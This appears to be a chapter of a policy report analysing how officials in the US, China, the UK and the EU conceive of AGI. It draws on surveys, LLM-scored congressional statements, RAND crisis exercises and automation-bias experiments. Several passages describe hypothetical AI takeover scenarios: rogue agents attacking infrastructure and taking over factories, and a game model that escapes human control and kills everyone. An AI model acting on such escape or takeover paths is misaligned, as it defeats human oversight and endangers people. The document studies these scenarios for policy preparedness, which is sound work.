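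An official who worries about losing control of AI and follows this advice might talk publicly about reliability, testing or competition with China. A researcher who searches speeches for "superintelligence" or "extinction" would classify that official as unconcerned. The researcher could also make the opposite error, because an official with no particular view on AGI may use the term when it is in the news.

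One interviewee's story suggests that even official texts can mislead readers about what politicians believe. A senior aide to a member of Congress became convinced that the government should take catastrophic risk more seriously. With the interviewee's help, the aide made a small change to the wording of a directive, and a significant amount of money went to ethics research. According to the interviewee, the member did not really care about the issue or understand it. Someone reading the directive later might reasonably have thought the member felt strongly about the issue.

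### What members of Congress have said

These problems affect every attempt to infer beliefs from the public record, including one that covers all of Congress. For a few hundred dollars, an independent analyst had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, search the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then used the statements to score each member on seriousness about AGI, concern about a danger to humanity, and focus on competition with China. The analyst compared the scores with a standard measure of each member's political ideology.

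Claude found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Of the rest, the analyst judged that about 20 took AGI seriously, almost equally divided between the parties. The analyst described ten of the 11 Democrats and independents on this list, but only four of the ten Republicans, as at least somewhat concerned about AI's safety. Most of the other Republicans on the list talked mainly about losing to China. Most members who spoke about AI mentioned China in some way, and the most conservative were more likely to mention little else.

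Some of the most worried members had technical backgrounds. Representative Bill Foster, who used neural networks as a physicist in the 1990s, has said he became more anxious because many strategies that evolve in living things are deceptive, and AI systems also develop by a kind of evolution. His reasoning is a clear example of the actor conception. Representative Don Beyer, who has been studying for a master's degree in machine learning, has said even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity is too large to ignore. That would place him among the one-third of the institute's respondents who set their limit below 1 percent.

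Many of the classifications rest on weaker evidence. One Republican counted as taking AGI seriously because he expected AI to be among the century's most consequential technological changes, but someone who regards AI as an ordinary tool could say the same. Another counted for comparing winning in AI to having the dollar as the world's reserve currency. Representative Dan Crenshaw is on the list because of a podcast he recorded in 2023 with a well-known critic of superintelligence. The analyst checked the quotations in the write-up and a sample of the scores, but acknowledged that scores from a language model are noisy and that Claude had made at least one small mistake.

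Members with no quotations may have said nothing about AGI because the subject never came up, because aides advised against it, or because they were briefed in secret. The analysis reasonably treats all of these as missing data, so the figure of "about 20 members" includes only those who have spoken in a certain way. The number who believe that AGI is coming could be much higher.

The list has also gone out of date. In September 2026 House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country needed safety measures to avoid an "out-of-control AGI", though without losing its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted to slow development, according to CBN News' *'Gambling with Our Lives'*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. None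 of the three was on the list. Johnson and Jeffries spoke just after the heads of three leading AI companies had called for a slower pace, which made it much safer for a politician to do the same.

Because the method is inexpensive, an analyst could repeat it by running the same prompts every few months. Changes in the scores would be more informative than any single set, since errors from the prompts and models would stay roughly the same. The analyst would have to keep using the same two models or run the old and new ones side by side.

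### Stated beliefs and working beliefs

There are several reasons to think that officials' stated beliefs about AI differ from the beliefs they act on, and the survey itself contains some of the evidence. A respondent who writes that there is a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI within ten years, and then goes back to a job buying AI systems for the Pentagon, has either not connected the two or does not fully believe the number. An estimate is also easy to give, and nobody will hold an anonymous respondent to it.

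Anonymity also allows people to state views that their employers would not welcome. The institute observed in its press release that support for regulation in the anonymous answers had not led to many public calls for it. It overstated that support, but the contrast is plausible. Nathan and Hyams found a similar gap between opinion and action. Their interviewees readily agreed that governments were unprepared, but those who dealt with specific problems every day soon turned to what they could achieve by extending existing practice. After a British official answered a question about the threats from future technology, the interviewer asked whether the answer would have been the same a year earlier, before Covid-19. The official moved quickly to the value of small teams with little red tape. Nathan and Hyams compare this with climate policy, where many senior officials have long accepted the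 science without taking decisive action.

Nathan and Hyams's interviewees, the institute's respondents and the CFR experts agree most strongly that governments are badly prepared. This agreement is less useful than it looks, because both Nathan and Hyams and the institute recruited people through contacts, who then suggested other contacts, so their samples favor people who already talk to each other. Policy specialists would also probably complain about slow government on unrelated subjects, such as bridges. The agreement is better evidence of what officials expect from their colleagues than of how they think about AI.

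No survey or interview study includes the US president or, as far as anyone can tell from anonymous results, the few advisers he listens to. The only evidence about them is their public remarks and the accounts of people who claim to know them. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that most of the administration is "accelerationist", and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most concerned about a runaway increase in AI's abilities. The source also doubted that the president understands the technology. Companies that want to shape regulation have reasons to describe the administration this way, so the claim about Bessent needs confirmation from another source.

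That week Trump went further than his usual talk of winning. Asked about the danger of advanced AI, he said, "We'll always have something to stop them," and added, "We'll have a little gear. Boom." This is a plain statement of the third premise of the race, that a superintelligence will remain under its owner's control. He may have believed it, or he may just have wanted to reassure voters and end the conversation. Within days he was also saying that the government could put up guardrails, and his administration had already shown interest in discussing them with China. If he were certain that AI could always be stopped, he would have less need for such talks, though he might still want them for the sake of trade or because Bessent did.

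## What crisis exercises and experiments show

Survey respondents can worry about losing control of AI and still ask for a balance between speed and safety, without saying what they would give up for either. In a policy exercise, officials have to advise a president about an invented emergency while colleagues question their reasons.

### How an exercise works

RAND runs a long series of these exercises, called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people meet for two hours, with no preparation. In many runs they play members of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present.

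An expert briefs the players and answers questions, and the players discuss their goals and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they advise the president again. They then judge their first advice in hindsight, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done to prevent the crisis. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts compare the notes from groups that faced the same scenario.

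Players in an exercise can ask for the facts they want, whereas a questionnaire writer has to guess in advance which facts matter. The second turn of an exercise also shows whether a new fact changes the players' advice.

Ordinary meetings put less pressure on people to decide than crisis exercises do. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), about 80 officials, researchers and others met at the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss AGI. One speaker defined AGI as mental labor that computing power could multiply, another as a "deception machine" that would leave governments confused, and a third as a system that could automate AI research. Nobody had to act on these definitions, and participants could agree on "no-regrets" steps that suited them all. The federation later proposed more wargaming, among other options.

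Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 people per run. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total in the hundreds.

### Two Moonshots

One scenario directly tests the beliefs behind the race to AGI. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company claims its system has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

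*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of the scenario. Players had to decide whether to believe the technical claims behind China's deadline and the company's request. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and they considered giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's program or speed up the American one, while those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

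Players gave more or less aggressive advice depending on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to reach it wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. This belief also affected how seriously players considered measures that could help American AI but destabilize relations with China.

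Players who heard the same news put it in different columns of the decision table. Someone with a wish-granter conception of superintelligence sees China's 12-month deadline as the date by which the United States could lose everything, while someone with a tool conception sees it as the start of a long period in which both countries learn to use a new technology.

This is better evidence than a survey would give that conceptions of AGI affect advice, but it does not show that the conceptions came first, because RAND did not assign definitions of AGI at random. A player who already wanted to confront China might have adopted whichever definition made confrontation look urgent, just as Khong's skeptics suspect officials of choosing a policy first and an analogy later.

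The company's announcement in the second turn became more realistic in September 2026, when OpenAI's president said he thought AGI had arrived. The players had wanted the government to be able to check such claims.

### An attack with no known culprit

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025. Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only one of the four groups consisted entirely of officials.

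The exercise opens with a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI agent was acting on its own, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks, which would be hard to get while the United States was preparing to fight China.

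An official who thinks of AI only as a tool would look for the person using it and might never consider that an AI agent was acting alone. If the official then blamed China, this misunderstanding of AI could contribute to a war.

Players avoided choosing where they could. They looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Robust decision making uses a computer model to apply the same logic.

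In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and nobody knows their motives. All four groups wanted to cooperate with China and to have ways to strike back at the agents, from cutting off one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. Players said they needed to understand the agents' motives to communicate with them, a problem that does not arise with a tool. The two groups that discussed the public's role could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared they would destroy equipment needed to end the crisis.

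Players in a later scenario also disagreed about what AI is. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants, in which a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Players' advice depended partly on whether they thought AI was a "force multiplier" for biological threats or a "game changer", and on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which would help in either case.

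### Intelligence Rising

In the two-turn RAND exercises, players advise one government and the other side's actions follow a script, whereas in Intelligence Rising, rival teams respond to each other. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes early versions of the game. The first had little structure, so players could explore many futures, but it was hard to find patterns in what they did. A later version added a built-in system for AI research, which some players got around by inventing new products or founding new organizations.

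TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Each turn, the teams decided how to spend limited resources, including how much to put into making AI more capable and how much into making it safe. Their research moved them along a "technology tree" of breakthroughs leading to human-level AI. They could also take political action, and the moderator told them how it changed the odds of other events.

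An hour into the game, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The simulated year was 2026, and human-level AI was within reach by 2027. No team had spent anything on safety research that turn. The moderator warned that a catastrophe would now happen sooner or later, but the teams distrusted each other and kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and eventually killed everyone.

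The players' decision to keep racing after such a clear warning could mean that distrust overwhelms caution, or that people with nothing to lose wanted to see what would happen. Three real AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, though making a public statement is easier than slowing down. Executives may still be more careful than the players because they have customers, employees and reputations to consider.

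The session matches what the organizers have seen elsewhere. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), drawing on 43 games over four years, emphasize that races between the teams are destabilizing, that international cooperation is important for avoiding catastrophe, that the interests of companies and countries are hard to reconcile, and that AI's abilities can change quickly. But as TIME points out, the game's rules already assume that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. The game can therefore show how people behave if AI is dangerous, but not whether it is.

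The exercises closest to real decisions are mostly secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began planning for AGI with several government departments in 2022. Officials met in the White House Situation Room and tried to anticipate American and Chinese moves, sometimes playing them against each other. Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended, so outsiders cannot tell whether they influenced policy. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the full-day exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios*.

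### Taking advice from a machine

Exercises show how groups reason, but only controlled experiments can show what caused a choice. In most experiments on AI and security, researchers study how people respond to a machine's advice. People may show automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its performance justifies. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification, and operators' habit of accepting its automated settings, contributed to accidents that killed three people. People may also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's good advice. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after overruling the ship's combat system, which had correctly identified the plane as civilian.

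In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was human or AI, whether it had been extensively tested, and whether its advice was correct.

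In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. Among those advised by AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about the technology, 25 percent for those who knew somewhat more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge teaches them its limits. This is worrying for governments, because an official who has taken a short course on AI may be among those who trust it most. Participants found a human more persuasive than an AI when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, but found an AI more persuasive when the adviser was described as still in testing or training.

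Participants had good reason to accept advice and change their answers, because they got an average of 2.65 out of five practice questions right, hardly better than guessing.

The same researchers and a colleague have since repeated the experiment with future officers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier study. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for the civilians. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when their adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, while testing made little difference to the civilians.

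Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference between the cadets and the civilians. A simpler explanation for part of it may be that the cadets were better at the task. They answered 77 percent of the practice questions correctly, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and Horowitz and Kahn had already found that people who did better in practice changed their answers less. The groups also took part at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that recognizing an airplane is the same task in both years, and that the average person's knowledge of AI has changed little. The claim about airplanes is fair, but the claim about AI is harder to accept now that chatbots are so common.

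The cadets' attitudes resemble the tool conception. They worried more than the civilians about AI's dangers and were less likely to think AI was more accurate than people, but they mostly rejected "sinister" as a description of it. They could still accept the actor conception, which does not require malice.

These results are weak evidence about how cabinet members would behave. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The earlier study assumed that ordinary people would do this task much as military personnel would, and the cadets' results are a reason to doubt that. Airplane recognition also has a right answer that a participant can usually check, unlike a decision about whether to build superintelligence. A student experiment came closer to the decisions national leaders face. *AI-nuclear integration*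 put participants in a simulated crisis like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged correctly that a warning of American missiles was false. The paper presents the results as evidence that automation bias could be dangerous even when a human makes the final decision.

### An experiment on metaphors

Telling people that an adviser is an AI is different from telling them what AI is like. Psychologists have tested whether metaphors change policy choices about crime. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported that people who read about crime as a beast attacking a city favored policing and punishment more than people who read about it as a virus. In 2014 Gerard Steen and colleagues ran a modified version of the test and found no effect. If anyone has run such an experiment on officials with metaphors for AI, the results are not widely known.

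A suitable experiment would give officials the same briefing about an unreleased model, with the same test results, except for one paragraph. One group would read a comparison to the atomic bomb, another to electricity, and a third to a brilliant recruit whose loyalty nobody has confirmed. A fourth group would get no comparison. The officials would then estimate the chance of losing control of the model and choose whether to race, deploy in stages or hold back.

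The researchers could then offer the trade deal from the decision-table example, which separates officials who race because they see AI as a tool from those who race because they see it as a wish-granter. If readers of the atomic bomb briefing refused the deal more often than readers of the electricity briefing, the metaphor would have changed their decisions as well as their vocabulary. The briefing should attribute the comparison to an outside commentator, because officials might otherwise reasonably take it as a hint about secret information.

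The main obstacle is finding enough officials. Suppose one metaphor raises the share who choose to race from 40 to 55 percent. Researchers would need about 170 people in each group, or 680 for all four, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey had 111 participants. With two groups of 55, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more.

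RAND already reruns scenarios with small changes, so it might be able to randomly assign groups to different briefings and test whether a metaphor's effect lasts through two hours of argument. Each group would count as one observation, so the experiment would need many runs.

### The designers' reply to their critics

The existing exercises also produce few independent observations, because one persuasive former official can sway a whole group. Fifty people in four rooms may therefore provide far fewer than 50 separate opinions. RAND mostly invited officials whose offices deal with AI or national security, people who had shown an interest in AI, and people its specialists recommended.

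The scripts also give players answers that real officials would have to work out for themselves. In Two Moonshots, American intelligence reports that China is racing to AGI, which is a major point of dispute outside the game. In Robot Insurgency, the second turn confirms that AI agents acted alone. Neither scenario can show whether officials would reach these conclusions from confusing evidence, like the first reports of the break-ins in summer 2026. RAND's analysts also search the notes for capabilities and plans that players wanted, so they are likely to find that the government lacks many. Players can ask for as much as they like because they have no budget to stay within, and they can propose a deal with China without having to defend it to Congress.

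Girven replies that the purpose is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues expect the US government to set much of its AI policy in response to crises, because it cannot foresee AGI's effects well enough to legislate for them in advance. They consider games useful precisely when nobody yet knows which factors matter. Sarma and colleagues add that defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, and that plans for hard cases often help in easier ones.

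Crisis exercises can produce useful lists of questions and missing capabilities even if the scenario never happens. In a rogue AI exercise, for example, officials may discover that they could not trace a cyberattack, a weakness that matters whether or not rogue AI ever appears. But this is not a reason to trust the exercises as a forecast of what a real cabinet would do.

Exercises can also make the dangers they portray seem more likely, because people find it easier to imagine something they have acted out. Ross Gruetzemacher, who moderated the Paris session of Intelligence Rising, told TIME he hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". To find out how much an exercise changes players' beliefs, researchers would have to record the players' forecasts before it and again some months later.

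## How China, the United Kingdom and the European Union see it

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, China is racing to reach AGI within 12 months. China's actual leaders have announced no such effort. Most of what they publish about AI is about getting factories, hospitals and government offices to use it, and many China specialists conclude that Beijing is not racing for AGI.

### China's plans for spreading AI

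In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, sent every ministry and province instructions titled *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. They call for smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent "penetration" by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, though officials did not define the measure. The instructions cover crop breeding, elder care and bidding for public contracts, and never mention AGI.

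China's Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, published in March 2026, mentions general AI once. Its list of technologies to encourage, such as AI agents and robots, includes "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in a translation by Euclera. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. But the Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", with no comparison to human minds, as the writer Johanna Costigan notes in Stanford DigiChina's forum of specialists, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). She adds that the government's work report for 2026 left the term out, and infers that officials regard AGI as a longer-term goal.

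In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that improves many industries at once, rather than AGI. He thinks China is instead competing on cheaper models, wider use and AI in physical machines.

Even if China is not racing to build AGI, it is competing hard in chips and in AI more broadly. Chan calls its effort to make advanced chips at home "Manhattan Project-like". The comparison fits chips better than AGI, because foreign companies have already built advanced chip factories and Chinese engineers can measure how far behind they are. In the DigiChina forum, the economist Martin Chorzempa notes that Chinese planners treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, as the American AI Action Plan does. They write of winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international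 competition".

### Evidence that China wants AGI too

Some Chinese companies openly pursue AGI. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said he wants to build it, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as his company's eventual goal. The Five-Year Plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach on state projects. A company could therefore pursue AGI with public money even if no minister had made it a national goal.

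Planners also want feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters. Such clusters could run services for hospitals or train a frontier model, so plans to build them do not show which use officials intend.

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* refers to "China's push toward AGI". It draws on Chinese scientific literature, which is good evidence of what laboratories are trying to do but weaker evidence of what national leaders will fund. CSET also warns that the United States and its allies cannot yet gather detailed enough information about Chinese programs. If so, the absence of a published AGI program is only modest evidence that none exists.

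CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers four interpretations of China's behavior and finds some truth in each. It concludes that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" it is in Silicon Valley, and might never become one.

Most of the CNAS report is about how AGI would change the rivalry, on the assumption that AGI is imminent or already exists. The analysts call their method informed speculation. They identify five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, a large-scale loss of control, and political effects that follow from the others. Their main argument is that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes that would not work.

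If CNAS is right, spreading AI through the economy is a sensible way to prepare for AGI, even if another country builds it first. A country with automated factories and experienced users could do well with a model it obtained months after the United States. This reasoning fails if the first superintelligence gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because even a few months' delay would then be too long. China's policy suggests that its leaders either do not expect this or think they cannot build superintelligence first. CNAS does not count on either, and advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first, and to run an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing it.

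### What Chinese officials mean by control

Xi Jinping compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet when he opened an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026 (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026). He wanted it to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and "always under human control". These remarks are close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology. But Xi also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", and he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes another line from the speech, about constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

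Premier Li Qiang had given a similar warning in June. Xinhua's official English report, *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026), gives his words as "technological runaway", while The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* (2026) gives them as "losing control of technology". Either phrase could describe a system that escapes its operators or a technology that spreads faster than governments can regulate it. Li then warned of serious consequences if governance failed to keep pace, which fits the second meaning better.

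These speeches had foreign audiences. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, the Shanghai meeting was a chance for Beijing to promote its own model of global AI development. At the World Economic Forum in 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned of "reckless competition among countries". He saw the race itself as the danger, a position that suits a country that is behind. MIRI also reprints his warning, but it wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to collect encouraging quotations. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) compiles similar statements from both countries. It looked only for statements that acknowledged safety threats or extreme risks, so it cannot show how common such views are.

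Documents for a domestic audience are better evidence. In September 2025 two bodies under China's internet regulator published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, with help from leading laboratories and from companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also says that AI might one day become self-aware and try to break free of human control, as the state newspaper China Daily reported, so the actor conception appears in an official text. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) argues that the framework mainly addresses Chinese officials and developers. The regulator released it during a domestic cybersecurity week, even though the UN General Assembly was meeting a week later. The first version led to draft technical standards within four months.

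The framework is not binding, however, and it covers nearly 30 risks. Sheehan and Singer judge that Beijing still gives development more weight than risk, and that its binding AI rules have mainly concerned political content. Wasil and Durgin quote requirements from 2024 that providers suspend a user who enters illegal or "unhealthy" material three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the same requirements, providers should be cautious about models that can deceive people or copy themselves. In the Five-Year Plan, "controllable" hardware and software means technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers. Counting how often Chinese officials mention control would therefore overstate how much they worry about losing control of AI.

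The Five-Year Plan names only data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as examples of AI risks, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an issue of AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organization Concordia AI. An earlier issue describes how CAICT, an influential state think tank, ranked AI risks in November 2025 by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control of AGI a "medium-low" priority because the harm, though very severe, was unlikely in the near term. An official using maximin would rank by severity alone and put this risk at the top. CAICT's ranking also predates the break-ins of summer 2026, which are a reason to raise its estimate of likelihood.

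A few Chinese scholars would go further. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed giving the State Council the power to suspend the development of AI systems that threaten human survival. He acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a general AI law.

### The United Kingdom: from superintelligence to security

In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said that in the most extreme cases people could lose control of AI completely, through what some call superintelligence. He thought this unlikely and told people not to lose sleep over it, but said the consequences would be "incredibly serious". Around the same time, his government's science office published five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI disappoints, and in another, a system has become so general that nobody can test it fully.

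Sunak did not want companies "marking their own homework", so he announced an AI Safety Institute to test frontier models for the government. He did not propose a law, asking how anyone could write sensible rules for something they did not yet understand. There is a good argument for this choice under deep uncertainty, since better information is useful whichever conception turns out to be right. Its weakness was that the institute needed companies' permission to test their models.

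A week later Sunak hosted a summit at Bletchley Park. He invited China despite objections from within his own party. The invitation makes sense if the danger comes from the technology as well as from a rival. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and describes the abilities of frontier models as poorly understood and hard to predict.

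The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models. In January 2025 it published a plan for economic growth through AI by Matt Clifford, an investor who had helped Sunak organize the summit. Clifford wanted Britain to be an "AI maker, not an AI taker". The next month, Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. Three days later the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the testing body the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would leave out bias and freedom of speech.

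Kyle's list describes people who misuse a tool, so the official language had moved from the actor conception to the tool conception. The institute's research changed less. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In 2026 the institute still tests frontier models and studies loss of control, and it houses the secretariat of Bengio and colleagues' safety report. Labour had not introduced a bill containing its promised rules by the start of that year. British policy therefore combines public optimism about growth with a technical body that takes the actor conception seriously, and it still relies on companies to cooperate.

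The timing of the new name suggests that Britain was also adapting to the Trump administration, which had just taken office and disliked talk of AI safety. The evidence is circumstantial, but Britain had reason to adapt. Its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, and its institute is useful only while American companies give it access to their models.

### The European Union: a threshold for an unknown danger

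The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a special category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely through the products built on them. Nobody can list those dangers in advance, so lawmakers chose a measurable threshold. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each managing about 400 trillion operations a second in practice, would need about 29 days to do that many.

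A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission may also add models below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists, and it may change the threshold.

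This resembles the triggers in an adaptive plan. Training computation is a proxy for danger, like the signs that flood planners monitor, with the advantage that developers know the figure before the model is finished. The duties apply whether or not officials agree on how likely a catastrophe is, or on whether AI is a tool or an actor.

The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations becomes a worse indicator of danger over time. At the central estimate of a threefold gain in training efficiency each year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would need about a ninth as many in 2026, well below the threshold. Developers also use more computation to train each model, so the threshold catches many models that are no longer exceptional. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. The Commission can correct both errors, but only if its staff notice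 them in time. A model above the threshold can still be released. The Act gives its developer a duty to look for unknown dangers and relies on the developer to find them.

Not all European governments wanted these duties. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on the most general models. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. This is some of the clearest evidence that a government's circumstances affect its policy, because governments in the same union, with the same information, sided with their own companies.

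The Act treats advanced AI as a product that needs safety checks, but some European leaders have begun to talk about it as a source of power. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. Dozens of scientists later asked her to retract the claim, which they traced to statements by the heads of American AI companies.

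*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study by RAND and the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, examines whether Europe is ready for AGI, defined as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. To estimate when AGI might arrive, the researchers compared existing forecasts, then checked whether a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would rule out an early date. They found it plausible that AGI will arrive between 2030 and 2040, and possibly sooner.

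Negele and colleagues judged Europe's readiness by how well its institutions follow frontier AI, how strong its position in the industry is, and how robust its policies are, and found it poor on all three. European companies were 6 to 12 months behind the best models, and Europe had about 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. Its strategies were becoming more ambitious but were not keeping pace with global competition. On this path, they write, Europe risks having to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline.

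The study reviews about 300 sources, all in English, which is a limitation in research on the policies of 27 countries with 24 official languages. Its main recommendation is modest: the Commission's president should order an AGI preparedness report, modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. A report is a reasonable first step under deep uncertainty, but Europe makes law slowly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, five years and four months later. On the same schedule, a proposal made in December 2026 would reach that stage in April 2032, after the start of the study's window.

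### Beliefs or position

China, Britain and the European Union all have much less computing power than the United States, and all three put wider use of AI near the center of their plans. The United States, home to the leading AI companies, talks the most about dominance. One would expect this pattern if officials' views followed from their country's position.

A government's position in the AI race does not fully explain its view of AGI. Europe and China are both behind, yet von der Leyen expected AI to achieve human-like reasoning within a year, while CAICT considered loss of control of AGI a distant problem. The difference may come partly from where officials get their ideas. Costigan observes that the AGI debate in the United States is largely a reaction to statements from the AI laboratories, whereas in China the government tells companies what to concentrate on. European officials also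 listen to the American laboratories.

China's position is the hardest to interpret. Chan attributes its priorities both to policy and to a shortage of chips and capital, caused partly by American export controls. Alibaba plans to spend about $53 billion on AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, about nine times as much per company per year. But Chinese officials were already planning to spread AI through industry in 2017, five years before the main controls, so the shortage cannot be the only reason. If China's leaders doubt they can win a race, they may also have persuaded themselves that it is not worth winning.

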